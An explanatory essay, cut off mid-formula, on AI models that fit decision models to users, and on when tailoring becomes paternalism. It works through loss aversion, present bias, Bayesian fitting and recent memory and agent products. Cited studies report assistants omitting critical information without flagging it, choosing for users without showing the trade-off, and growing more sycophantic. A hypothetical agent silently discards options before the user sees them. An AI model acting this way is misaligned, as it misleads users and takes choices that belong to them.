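# When Fitting an Assistant to Each User's Decision Model Becomes Paternalism

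## What it means to fit a decision model to a user

An AI assistant is a program, usually built on a large language model, that answers questions in ordinary language and increasingly carries out tasks for its user. An assistant with a memory can use what it has stored to estimate how the user makes decisions, such as how much they fear losing money, how much less they value a reward next month than one today, and which errors they repeat. A decision model is a formal account of how a person turns beliefs and values into choices, including any systematic errors. Fitting the model to a user means setting its adjustable numbers, called parameters, so that it matches what that user has said and done. The result is the user's fitted model.

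A household pays a fixed price for electricity, and its supplier offers a variable tariff that is equally likely to save £150 or add £100 to the bill over a year. The customer asks an assistant whether to switch. On average, switching saves £25. But this customer has turned down several similar offers, and if the assistant has a record of those refusals, it could estimate that losing £100 would hurt this customer as much as gaining £200 would please them. It could then recommend the fixed tariff because the customer would hate a bad year, or it could treat the fear of loss as a bias that costs the customer £25 a year on average and argue for the switch. Either reply would be meant to help, but would rest on a judgement about the customer that they never asked for.

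This raises the worry about paternalism. Paternalism is, roughly, replacing a person's judgement about their own affairs with one's own, for their good. Means paternalism is the narrower kind that intervenes only in how people pursue their goals, not in the goals themselves. Philosophers dispute the exact boundaries of both, but these rough definitions are enough to show the difficulty with the tariff.

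### Three kinds of personalisation

Decision-model personalisation uses an estimate of how a person chooses and where they go wrong. Most of what companies sell as personalisation has little to do with such estimates. Some of it adjusts style, such as giving short answers, using a formal tone or avoiding jargon, and some of it uses remembered facts, such as a nut allergy or the make of the user's camera. An estimate of how the user decides gives an assistant much more reason to second-guess a request than tone or stored facts do.

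Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, made similar distinctions before public chatbots had such features at scale. Their "preference personalisation" covers style, meaning length, formality and technicality, and their "knowledge personalisation" covers content. Another category, adapting to a user's values or ideology, comes closer to a decision model. But values are only one part of a decision model, since two people with the same values can handle risk or delay very differently.

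In practice the kinds overlap, and a preference about style can lead an assistant to choose for the user. *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) put 100 everyday decision questions to five language models and changed only what the memory contained. When the memory included the purely stylistic line "Prefers short, simple answers", more answers lacked a critical item, meaning information that would change the decision or protect the user. The share rose from 16% to 64% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 4% to 12% for GPT-6 Luna, and between 78% and 96% of the deficient answers gave no sign that anything was missing. Twenty of the questions depended on the user's own priorities, such as whether to buy term or whole life insurance. On these, with the same line in memory, Gemini picked an option without setting out the trade-off in 38% of answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 33% and GPT-6 Luna in 3%. With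 neutral memory almost no answer did so. One reply told a parent of two young children to take the train to Edinburgh, citing the carbon footprint. Because the models differ so widely, memory as such does not produce this fault, and developers can largely avoid it.

Facts an assistant remembers about a user can also influence that user's choices. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) had 240 people rank three comparably good pharmaceutical stocks, discuss them with an AI that argued for a ranking fixed in advance, and rank them again. The AI matched its manner to some participants' personalities, and for some it framed its arguments to suit their demographics and values while keeping the recommendation and evidence the same. Matching the manner had no reliable effect on the rankings. Tailoring the arguments raised the share of people who reconsidered from 35.0% to 59.2%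 and roughly doubled the odds of a larger move towards the AI's ranking. The tailoring did not lead participants to rate the AI as more correct or trustworthy.

Nobody in that experiment had estimated how the participants dealt with risk, so an assistant can evidently shift decisions without a decision model. The model adds an estimate of which way a person errs, and therefore a reason to push them in the other direction.

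A decision model can be as simple as a line in the assistant's notes, if the assistant relies on it to predict or correct choices. In another of Cahyono's tests, the user remarked during an unrelated chat that they got anxious and were hopeless with numbers and forms. The five models wrote this into their notes in 78% to 100% of episodes, and GPT-6 Luna turned it into a general rule to "avoid making tasks feel overwhelming". Inferring character from behaviour is even riskier. According to *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation* (2026), methods that settle on one interpretation of a person's browsing tend to assume that every careful shopper is an anxious introvert, and then predict the opposite of what is true. Someone who compares three kettles may be anxious, short of money, or knowledgeable about kettles.

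### Preferences, mistakes and tastes

"What the user wants" can mean several things, and a decision model is no use until we know which one it is meant to capture.

A stated preference is what the user says they want, in a request, a setting or an answer to a question. For example, someone asks an assistant to find them a gym with a pool. A revealed preference is the ranking of options that best explains the user's past choices. The same person has paid for a gym all year, gone twice, and walked by the river most evenings, which suggests that they rank the walk above the gym. A reflective preference is what the user would want after getting relevant information and thinking about it. If this person saw that each gym visit had cost £200 and remembered that they enjoyed both swims, they might decide to pay per visit at the public pool, which is neither what they asked for nor what they had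 been doing.

A mistake is a choice that works against the chooser's own goals. Someone who wants to clear two credit cards as cheaply as possible makes a mistake if they put their spare money towards the card with the lower interest rate. A taste is something a person likes or dislikes, however unusual. Someone who pays £30 more for a morning flight because they hate arriving in a strange town after dark is acting on a taste. The distinction is hard to apply because the same purchase can be a mistake for one buyer and reflect a taste for another.

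The assistant cannot observe any of this directly. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) points out that agents that shop for people rely on proxies, which they infer from prompts, earlier context, past behaviour and demographic information. Feedback helps less than one might expect. *Toward Personal Intelligence Through Cooperative Observation* (2026) distinguishes the user's rating of an action from its real value to the user, because the consequences that matter may show only later. For example, a traveller may approve a hotel booking on Monday and find out on Friday that the hotel is next to a nightclub.

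### Four formulas

Expected utility is the usual starting point. A person facing uncertain outcomes x₁, x₂ and so on, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, values the whole prospect at

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … = Σ pᵢu(xᵢ)

where u, the utility function, gives the worth of each outcome to that person. In words: multiply the worth of each outcome by its chance of happening, and add up. If every pound counts the same, the variable tariff comes to 0.5 × 150 − 0.5 × 100 = +25, and the customer should switch. A curved u, on which each extra pound adds a little less, produces caution. But over a range of £250 the curve is almost straight for most households, so curvature on its own is a poor explanation for refusing this offer.

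Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in 1979, does better with such refusals. In this model people value gains and losses from a reference point, weigh losses more heavily and distort probabilities. Its value function is

v(x) = x^α for gains (x ≥ 0)

v(x) = −λ(−x)^α for losses (x < 0)

Here x is the change from the reference point. The exponent α, normally between 0 and 1, makes each further pound matter less than the one before. The multiplier λ is loss aversion, or how much more a loss weighs than an equal gain. With α set to 1 for simplicity and λ set to 2, the tariff is worth 0.5 × 150 − 0.5 × 2 × 100 = −25. The offer has not changed, but under this model the customer does better to refuse it.

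The full theory also replaces each probability p with a decision weight w(p), which is typically larger than p when p is small. A user who treats a 5% risk of breaking a £400 phone as if it were 10% sees an expected loss of £40 instead of £20, so they buy the £30 insurance.

The customer's choice also depends a good deal on the reference point, which no one observes. A customer who had already budgeted for a bill £100 higher would not see the bad year as a loss, and would accept the variable tariff even with the same λ.

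Present bias concerns time. With u₀ for what happens now and u₁, u₂ and so on for what happens in later periods, the value of a plan is

U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

The factor δ is ordinary impatience, a steady discount for each period of delay. The factor β, when it is below 1, further reduces the value of everything that is not immediate. Suppose a customer wants the new tariff and values it at £25, arriving next month, but would pay £20 to avoid the paperwork today. With β at 0.7 and δ close to 1, doing the paperwork now is worth −20 + 0.7 × 25 = −2.5, so the customer puts it off. Doing it next month, for a benefit the month after, is worth 0.7 × (−20 + 25) = +3.5, so the customer sincerely plans to do it then. Next month the calculation gives −2.5 again, and the customer puts it off again. Steady impatience alone never produces this reversal, which is why a low β looks more like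 an error than a low δ does, though people dispute that as well.

Real choices are also inconsistent from one day to the next. Choice noise is this randomness, and modellers usually assume that people choose better options more often but not always. For a yes-or-no offer the standard form is the logit rule:

P(accept) = 1/(1 + exp(−θV))

V is the value of accepting minus the value of refusing, calculated with whichever formula above is in use, and θ measures how sharply the person responds to V. When θ is 0, the person accepts half the time regardless of V, and when θ is very high, they nearly always take the better option. With θ at 0.04 per pound, a customer who values the tariff at +25 accepts it 73% of the time, and one who values it at −25 accepts 27% of the time. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence of loss aversion, since a customer who isn't loss averse would still refuse about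 one time in four.

The errors in a decision model can also lie in beliefs. In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025) modelled a user who acts sensibly on a faulty memory. Their simulated user sees an object in one room of a T-shaped maze and must then walk to the arm that matches it. The user chooses moves by the many-option version of the logit rule, but calculates the value of each move from memories that decay. The method recovered the rate of decay from fewer than 100 observed actions. The program was given the maze and the general form of the forgetting, and there were no human subjects, so the study shows only that such fitting can work in principle.

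Fitting does not always work, even in principle. A model is identifiable if the available data could single it out from its rivals, and *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), which fits prospect theory to risky choices, describes a clear case where this fails. When every option is a loss, λ and θ both multiply every value, so the choices depend only on their product. A λ of 2 with a θ of 0.04 gives exactly the same predictions as a λ of 1 with a θ of 0.08, however many choices one collects. An assistant that has only seen a customer choose between insurance policies therefore cannot tell a strong dislike of losses (high λ) from consistent choosing (high θ). The paper drops λ in this case and fits separate measures of sharpness for gains and for losses, using the ratio between them as a stand-in for loss aversion.

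A more basic precaution is to check that a fitted model predicts choices well before interpreting its parameters. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) applies this precaution to language models, and it holds for people too. If a model predicts a person's choices badly, a fitted λ of 2 does not reliably describe that person.

### Memory and action in late 2026

For a long time this was a subject for laboratories, because a chatbot that began each conversation from nothing had no history to fit a model to. OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory in April 2024, at first mostly for things users asked it to remember. A year later OpenAI added a background process that draws on past conversations without being asked, and in June 2026 it began to release a much stronger version.

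OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the announcement of that version, distinguishes instructions about how to respond, personal constraints such as being vegetarian, and implicit preferences, such as for local suggestions when the user lives near San Francisco. In one sample answer, ChatGPT plans a few days in Singapore for a user it remembers as liking wildlife photography and quiet dinners. It ranks five activities and advises skipping the resort island of Sentosa unless the user specifically wants a beach.

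This is mostly content personalisation. The announcement mentions no estimate of how anyone weighs losses or delay. Still, ranking activities for a particular person requires weighting their likes and dislikes, and the answer does not show the weights. Users can review and correct a summary of what ChatGPT has stored. But Caswell (2026) reported in *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* that the profile includes things the user never typed and that OpenAI admits users cannot see all of it.

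The data needed for a proper decision model is also becoming available. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), the company began letting US users of the free version connect their financial accounts on 2 October 2026. A year of bank transactions records a user's choices and their prices, which is close to what an economist would ask for. Rahman and colleagues put the number of people who already ask generative AI for financial advice at more than 200 million a month.

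Assistants can now act on a user's behalf. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI launched Dots, agents that keep working between conversations. On 2 December it opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month; individual users had previously needed a $100 plan. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a Dot can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts and services the user lets it access. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* also lists travel arrangements and meetings. Meta and the startup Instinct offer rival products.

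Users set limits on what a Dot does alone, and Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, noted that it asks for approval before sensitive actions. US subscribers can approve its purchases through a payment feature called ChatGPT Wallet, as Keverenge (2026) described in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*. But OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* also promises assistants that learn what matters to the user and "find ways to help before you ask". To do that, an assistant has to estimate what the user would have asked for.

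### One fitted model, four acts

Even if an assistant has correctly fitted a λ of 2 to the electricity customer, that estimate alone does not determine what the assistant should recommend.

The assistant could explain the two tariffs, mention that the customer has turned down similar gambles before, and say what follows if they want to stay that cautious and what follows if they don't. The customer can then see the assistant's estimate of their caution and reject it.

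The assistant could ask the customer whether an extra £100 in a bad year would be a problem or only an annoyance. It may be able to use the reply to correct the model as well as settle the choice. If the customer has rent to pay and no savings, there was a good reason for the earlier refusals, and its effect had been included in λ.

It could steer the customer by arranging what they see. Putting the fixed tariff first and describing the variable one by its worst year favours staying, while leading with the average saving of £25 favours switching. Both versions can be entirely true. The tailored arguments in the stock experiment worked this way, using the same evidence to support the same recommendation.

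The assistant could also sign the contract itself, or set up the switch to go through unless the user objects by Friday. The second option makes switching the default, which is what happens if the user makes no choice. For someone with strong present bias, who means to look at the email and never does, this default comes close to a decision made for them.

Zhu and colleagues built a small version of this ladder into their simulated assistant. It can learn to give a subtle reminder when the user's memory is fairly good, and to tell the user directly what to do when the memory decays badly. More direct help is easy to justify there because the maze has a fixed goal. The user wants to reach the right arm of the T, and any other outcome is a failure. There is no similarly fixed answer to whether the electricity customer should mind losing £100.

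Requiring approval deals with only part of this. In one of OpenAI's examples, a Dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. The user can see the whole proposal. But suppose an agent looking for cheaper electricity uses a λ of 2 to discard every variable tariff before reporting back. It has nothing to ask approval for, and the customer never learns that there was a choice to make.

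## Choosing what to serve: the request, past choices or the fitted model

An agent that discards tariffs before its user sees them is following some rule about what the user wants. Developers can choose from three broad rules. The assistant can follow the user's request, the preferences implied by the user's past choices, or a fitted model's estimate of the user's goals.

To compare them, it helps to separate evidence from authority. Evidence helps the assistant work out what the user wants. Something has authority if the assistant should act on it even when the evidence supports something else. A doctor treats a patient's description of pain as evidence about the illness, but a patient's refusal of surgery has authority. The doctor must respect it even if a scan suggests surgery would help.

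| Policy | Evidence | What has authority | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the request | The user's words, settings and answers | The user's instruction | Instructions can be vague, ill-informed or at odds with each other |
| Follow past choices | Purchases, clicks, time spent | The ranking that best explains those choices | The assistant repeats habits and impulses as if they were wishes |
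| Follow the fitted model | Words and choices, plus assumptions about how people err | The aim that the model attributes to the user | A wrong assumption produces a wrong aim, which the user may never see |

### A task the user always plans and never does

Suppose a user can claim back some travel expenses by spending an evening on the forms. On the same scale, they rate the effort at 6 and the refund, which arrives a month later, at 8. The user has the same present bias as the customer who kept putting off the tariff paperwork, with β at 0.7 and δ at 1. Tonight the refund counts for only 0.7 × 8 = 5.6, less than the effort, so the user skips the forms. If they plan to do the forms next month, the effort is in the future too and counts for only 0.7 × 6 = 4.2, against 5.6 for the refund. So in March the user sincerely asks the assistant to make sure the claim gets done in April, but in April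 they would rather skip it.

An assistant that follows the March request will press the user to file the claim, while one that follows the record of, say, five months without a claim will not. A model with β at 0.7 explains both the plan and the skipping by valuing the same evening as a gain of 1.4 from a month away and a loss of 0.4 on the night. The formula doesn't make either value the user's real valuation. An economist might set β to 1 to "remove the bias", which gives a gain of 2 and a clear recommendation to file. That favors the user's view when planning over their view on the night, and it needs a justification from outside the model, whether or not some true preference lies behind the choices.

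Following the request is not simple, because on the April evening the user will ask the assistant to leave the claim until May. If the assistant always follows the latest instruction, it can obey every one and the claim will never be filed. If it follows the earlier one, it overrides a clear order from an adult about their own evening. AI Futures' *Voice Assistants Become Choice Assistants?* recalls Ulysses, who told his crew in advance to tie him to the mast and keep him there when he asked to be released. But a user who only asks for help with a claim has given no such instruction.

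Even a developer who gives the March plan no authority should want a record of it, because the assistant needs it to distinguish present bias from steep ordinary impatience. The skipped evenings are consistent with both. A user with β at 1 and δ at 0.7 a month would also value filing tonight at −0.4, and would also skip it. But they would not plan to file next month either, because that is worth −0.7 × 6 + 0.49 × 8 = −0.28.

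### What clicks can and cannot show

AI Futures describes a hypothetical user who decides on Saturday to stop watching series on weeknights and then, on Tuesday, wants another episode. The voice assistant "Neoclassical Alice" assumes that choices reveal preferences, so it starts the next episode before the user asks. "Behavioral Alice" arranges the user's options to favour an early night and the promotion they hope for. Neoclassical Alice has the further problem that every episode it starts adds to the record it learns from.

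A platform can go wrong in this way even if its only aim is to make its users happy. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away, though refilling it would have been fine if it had held salad.

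Their model splits the user into an impulsive side and a forward-looking side. The user goes through a stream of posts or videos. Each item is worth v on average to the forward-looking side while its interest lasts, and takes up time that would be worth W elsewhere. After each item, the interest survives with probability q. But with probability p an item hooks the impulsive side, and then the user moves on to the next one whether or not they are still getting anything out of it. The expected length of a session, T, and the user's expected net benefit, S, are

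T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the part of the session that the user values, and the second covers the part where impulse keeps them going. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content, and a higher p makes sessions longer and leaves users worse off.

Suppose v = 1.4, W = 1 and q = 0.8. With no moreishness (p = 0), a session lasts 5 items on average and leaves the user 2 better off. With p at 0.5, it lasts 6 items and the benefit falls to 1. With p at two thirds, it lasts 7 items and the benefit is zero. Beyond that point the user, who can foresee what a visit will be like, stops coming. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever moreishness is the only thing a platform can vary, the setting that maximises engagement leaves the user with no net benefit. But if the platform had reached 7 items by holding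 the user's interest for longer, with p still at zero, the user would be 2.8 better off, so session length alone doesn't show how much the user benefits.

In the model, when content that is more moreish is also more valuable, a little more of it can help the user, up to a point. Kleinberg and colleagues choose to have S measure only the benefit to the user's forward-looking side, and they treat the impulsive side as an obstacle. That is reasonable for someone who regrets their evenings online, but it is an assumption of the model, and the same choice as setting β to 1 for the expenses claim.

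How far people's clicks diverge from their considered wishes depends on the content. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that the engagement-based algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed, then asked whether the user wanted to see tweets like these. The algorithm's tweets were angrier, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostile to political opponents, by 0.24. Overall, users still wanted them very slightly more than the recent tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they wanted the algorithm's political tweets less, by 0.18, so engagement was a bad guide to their wishes on politics, though a tolerable one for most of the feed.

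Milli and colleagues built a third feed for each user from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that the user most wanted to see. This feed was less angry and less partisan, but almost all of the drop in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the other political side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as before. The analysis was exploratory, and a platform with millions of posts could probably find civil ones from the other side to include. Still, the experiment gives no reason to assume that people's stated preferences reflect their better selves.

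### Asking people what they want

How users are asked what they want affects the answer. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), some participants described what they wanted in an interview and others filled in a structured form. Of those interviewed, 48% preferred the resulting feed to a baseline feed, while 29% preferred the baseline. Among those who used the form, the split was 33% to 28%, which is no clear gain. A developer who tries a settings page, sees little improvement and concludes that users don't know what they want may only have shown that the page was a poor way to ask.

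People may also find it easier to say what a good feed looks like when it isn't theirs. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, asked 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 to put together a news feed for an imaginary person. The participants rated their feeds as more satisfying than one that maximised engagement, and the news sources in them were more reliable. The researchers used an imaginary person to reduce the temptation to give answers that sound good, but this meant that nobody had to use the feed they made. The study also included only people whose stated and revealed preferences differed, so it cannot show how common such a gap is.

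Users of Meta's social network Threads can already steer their feed with written requests such as "more NBA news" or "less politics". A language model turns each request into a search plan that shapes the feed for up to a week. In *Dear Algo*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had human raters check 89 posts that the automatic filter had passed as relevant. The raters judged 84 of them fully relevant, although they often disagreed with one another at first. A platform can therefore carry out written requests with some precision.

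It is much less clear whether people were better off. Users' sessions rose by 4% to 9% in the week after their first request, depending on how they made it. But there was no comparison group, and people may write such requests just when they are becoming keener on the app. Sessions are also an ambiguous measure. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the forward-looking side decides whether to open the app, so more visits would be a better sign than longer ones. But Wang and colleagues counted every hour in which someone used Threads as a session, so one long evening counts as several sessions. They propose a randomised trial with fulfilment of the request as the main outcome, which would be a much better test.

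Stated preferences about chatbots usually take the form of ratings. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Leqi and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbot answers two years earlier. Each person talked with four versions of a model without knowing which was which. After the opening reply, people preferred the version trained on their own earlier ratings in 31.8% of trials, the one trained on everyone's ratings in 28.5%, the unmodified model in 22.0%, and one given a written profile of the user in 17.7%. Training on a person's own ratings therefore added little to the gain from pooled ratings. The profile version lost largely because its answers were shorter.

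Training on ratings also made the models half a point more sycophantic on a ten-point scale, and people rated more sycophantic conversations higher even after the researchers controlled for length. A rating is an explicit judgement, but someone who gives one seconds after a compliment may be acting as impulsively as someone who clicks. People wrote first, or most, to the version they rated or ranked best in only about 30% to 39% of cases, compared with the 25% or so expected from picking at random among four.

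Ratings also come too early, as with the hotel that turned out to be next to a nightclub. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) followed eight people for two weeks and collected second ratings for 71 of their conversations, on average 44 hours after the first. Some participants changed their minds after cooking the recipe or running the code. Eight people are too few to say how often this happens.

### Predicting what people would like to want

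A fitted model can be trained to predict something that appears in neither the user's request nor their past choices. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest test of this. First, 898 people scored news articles on how much they actually wanted to read them and how much they would ideally want to. The researchers used these scores to train one model to predict actual preferences and another to predict ideal ones, using only a person's reactions to other articles. Then 6,488 new people reacted to 42 posts and received either a recommendation based on one of the two models or a random recommendation.

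In 2,504 cases the two models would have recommended different articles. For example, the ideal model was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, and the actual model a story about a paternity scandal. Among these people, 52% accepted the actual-preference article and 40% the ideal-preference one. People who got the actual-preference article also enjoyed it more (4.02 against 3.52 on a seven-point scale). But readers of the ideal-preference article felt more strongly that it had made them better off (3.91 against 3.20) and were willing to pay about a fifth more for the service.

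The alternative to accepting was a random article from a set of ten, and 60% of people chose that over the article that best fitted their own ideals. The researchers then had everyone read the recommended article anyway, and the benefits did not differ measurably between those who had accepted it and those who had not. A defender of overriding people's choices could hardly ask for a more favourable result, but it concerns only one article, and people may say that a worthy article did them good because they think it ought to have. The study also did not compare ideals with clicks, since the "actual" preferences were survey answers too.

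Prediction can also fail badly. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) tested whether four language models could tell which outputs of a personalised research tool its users had disliked. The models had the users' background information, including their papers and what they had highlighted, and six worked examples. Each disliked output came with two that the same user had liked, so always answering "liked" would be right two times in three. None of the four models did better. An assistant this poor at predicting dislike should not overrule a request based on its predictions.

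People also find personalisation less acceptable when it relies on inferences about them than when it uses the feedback and preferences they give. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, participants rated personalisation based on their ratings and stated preferences at an average of 74.2 on a 100-point scale of acceptability, compared with 52.5 for personalisation based on things like chat history, demographics or psychological traits. They could see how the inferred kind would be useful, but felt less comfortable with it and less in control.

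### Matching an agent to its user's attitude to risk

An assistant that acts alone also needs a policy on risk. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) distinguish stated and revealed preferences from deep preferences, which would best satisfy the user's deep values and commitments. They set deep preferences aside as the hardest to elicit. They also argue that if deep preferences differ from what the user says and does, developers would have to impose standards that did not come from the user. They leave open the choice between stated and revealed preferences, and suspect that it depends on the agent's role.

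They describe two such roles, the proxy agent and the off-the-shelf tool. A proxy agent represents its user and should take risks as the user would. An off-the-shelf tool is meant to get good results, so its developers decide how it handles risk, or offer a few versions to choose from. For the electricity customer with a λ of 2, a proxy would keep the fixed tariff, while a tool built to maximise average savings would switch.

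The choice between these roles depends partly on why the customer is cautious. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a financial adviser who secretly takes a wild gamble with a cautious client's pension and wins. If the client is cautious only to end up with enough money, they have lost nothing they value. But if they care about not having such risks taken with their savings, they have lost something even though they are richer. In that case, an agent that corrects for loss aversion removes part of what it is supposed to protect.

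Copying the user isn't straightforward either, because people are cautious about more than one thing. In the pension illustration that Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce, $10,000 invested in 1970 would have grown by 2014 to about $390,000 in a conservative portfolio, with a worst loss of 14%, and $892,000 in an aggressive one, with a worst loss of 44%. Someone who hates to see their savings fall will pick the conservative portfolio, but often the same person also fears being poor in old age and may need the aggressive one. An instruction to defer to their attitude to risk doesn't specify which fear to defer to.

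Clatterbuck and colleagues draw on the philosopher Johanna Thoma to set out three positions on acting for another person: one must adopt that person's attitude to risk, one may use any reasonable attitude, or an outside standard fixes a particular one. They develop seven designs for an agent from these positions. The first defers entirely to the user. The second defers within limits that rule out recklessness, the third starts with a default that the user's behaviour can partly shift, and the fourth bases its settings on the user's demographic group. The other three give developers most of the control: a menu of agents with fixed attitudes, an agent whose fixed attitude varies with the subject, and an agent with one fixed attitude for everything.

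Deference also requires a reliable measurement, and the standard laboratory method, which asks people to choose between imaginary gambles, does poorly. When the economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury paid out real money, people became more cautious, and increasingly so as the stakes rose. Raising imaginary stakes did not have this effect. Which people appear most cautious also depends on the method used. If an assistant set λ to 2.13 after a ten-question quiz, that value would be more precise than the quiz could support.

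A more direct question works better. In a survey of 22,000 Germans, asking people how willing they were to take risks gave a fairly reliable estimate of their general attitude to risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues therefore suggest starting with users' ratings of themselves from 0 to 10 and sorting them into five broad classes. For an international flight, an agent would get the most cautious class to the airport six hours early, the middle class three hours early and the boldest one hour early. It could then adjust to what the user does, but only within one area of life, so that a habit of arriving at airports with little time to spare would not affect how it handles their pension. Developers still decide what counts as a cautious arrival time, and many people who would rate themselves at 1 would strongly object to arriving six hours early.

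### Whether preferences should be the target at all

All of these policies assume that the assistant should satisfy preferences of some kind. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that this is the wrong target for a general assistant. People work out their preferences from more basic values and reasons, often on the spot. Preferences vary with context, change over time and depend on other people. Sometimes they are incomplete, as when someone choosing between two careers ranks neither above the other. When preferences conflict or are incomplete, an assistant can't act on an instruction to satisfy them.

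An assistant could instead aim at what the user would want if they were better informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this fix where a preference changes because the person has learned something. It doesn't help when people change in other ways, such as by adapting to bad circumstances or taking up a new way of life, because their later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones.

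*Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes the related objection that people form preferences partly through their interaction with an assistant, so the assistant could score well on satisfaction by changing what its user wants. The score would look the same as if the assistant had served the user well.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead hold an assistant to the standards of its role, as we do with human assistants. A good assistant does not assume it knows for certain what the person wants. It recognises that some choices are hard and leaves them to the person, respects the values behind a request, and takes other people into account. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept a system that fits a user's preferences and optimises for them in narrow jobs such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade quality against cost.

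Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that no assistant can meet such standards without knowing a good deal about its user, including the user's past choices. They treat preferences as data, and say that an assistant must still learn each user's preferences and how to help in light of them. They differ from the other policies on authority. Their standards leave some room for dispute here, because they hold both that a person's values can take priority over an immediate request and that an assistant should not try to optimise that person's life. On the April evening, with the user on the sofa and the claim unfiled, one could cite either principle.

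In a case like this, the most defensible approach is to let the user's current instruction decide what happens and use the record and the fitted model to make better offers. In the model, the user skips the forms because the effort counts for 6 and the refund for only 5.6 on the night. If the assistant fills in the dates and amounts beforehand, reducing the effort to 5, the user will do the rest that evening without anyone having to decide which of the user's selves to obey.

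## Estimating which decision model fits one person

Even an assistant that uses a fitted model only to make better offers has to fit it, usually from a handful of choices. Statisticians normally do this by listing candidate models, collecting the person's choices or answers, and calculating how probable each model makes those responses. They combine that with what they know about other people, compare the models, and test the best ones on choices they didn't use for fitting. This gives a probability for each model and a range for each parameter, which an assistant discards if it stores only "user is loss averse."

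### Three Sundays at the market

A trader who sells clothes from a market stall can book an extra pitch on Sundays. A dry Sunday brings in £200, a wet one loses £100, and the two are equally likely. The trader's assistant handles the bookings and considers two models of how the trader decides. The first is a value maximiser, who counts every pound the same, so the pitch is worth V = 0.5 × 200 − 0.5 × 100 = +50. The second is loss averse and multiplies losses by λ = 2.25, the typical value Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992, which gives V = 0.5 × 200 − 0.5 × 2.25 × 100 = −12.5.

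Both choose noisily, following the logit rule with θ at 0.05 per pound. The value maximiser then refuses the pitch with probability 1/(1 + exp(2.5)) = 0.076, and the loss-averse trader with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.625)) = 0.651. A model's likelihood is the probability of the person's choice under that model. Bayes' rule multiplies each likelihood by the model's prior, its probability before the choice, and rescales the results to sum to 1. If the assistant starts from even odds, one refusal raises the probability of loss aversion to 0.651/(0.651 + 0.076) = 0.90.

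Suppose the trader refuses again the next week and accepts the week after. If the three decisions are independent, their likelihoods multiply. The likelihood of all three is 0.651 × 0.651 × 0.349 = 0.148 under loss aversion and 0.076 × 0.076 × 0.924 = 0.0053 under value maximising. The probability of loss aversion therefore rises to about 0.97.

The 0.97 is the probability that the trader is loss averse if one of the two models compared is right, so it doesn't amount to near certainty about the trader. The result changes a great deal if the calculation includes a third model, in which the trader accepts at random half the time, whatever the offer.

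| | Value maximiser | Loss averse | Decides on a whim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of refusing | 0.076 | 0.651 | 0.5 |
| Likelihood of two refusals and one acceptance | 0.0053 | 0.148 | 0.125 |
| Final probability, two candidates | 0.03 | 0.97 | not considered |
| Final probability, three candidates | 0.02 | 0.53 | 0.45 |

The whim fits the record almost as well as loss aversion does, and some other decision models would fit it exactly as well as loss aversion, such as a value maximiser who values a free Sunday at £62.50.

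More Sundays like these would distinguish loss aversion from whim only slowly, but a different offer would do it faster. Suppose a bigger market would bring in £400 on a dry day and lose £100 on a wet one. A loss-averse trader would accept 99% of the time, and a trader who decides on a whim would accept half the time. A refusal would raise the probability of whim from 0.45 to 0.97, while an acceptance would raise the probability of loss aversion from 0.53 to 0.68.

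Fixing λ at 2.25 was also artificial. If every λ is equally likely beforehand and θ is 0.05, the three decisions leave a 90% chance that λ lies between about 1.5 and 3.5. Someone at the low end would be indifferent to the variable electricity tariff, and someone at the high end would strongly dislike it. In practice the assistant doesn't know θ either, which widens the range.

### Borrowing from other people

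The even odds at the start were a guess. If the assistant knew that only one in five comparable traders is loss averse, the first refusal would raise the probability to 0.68 instead of 0.90, and the full record would raise it to 0.87 instead of 0.97. With so little data, the starting probability matters a lot, so it's better to estimate it from other people's choices.

Hierarchical Bayes does this by treating each person's parameter as a draw from a population:

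p(λᵢ | choices) ∝ p(choices of person i | λᵢ) × p(λᵢ | μ, σ)

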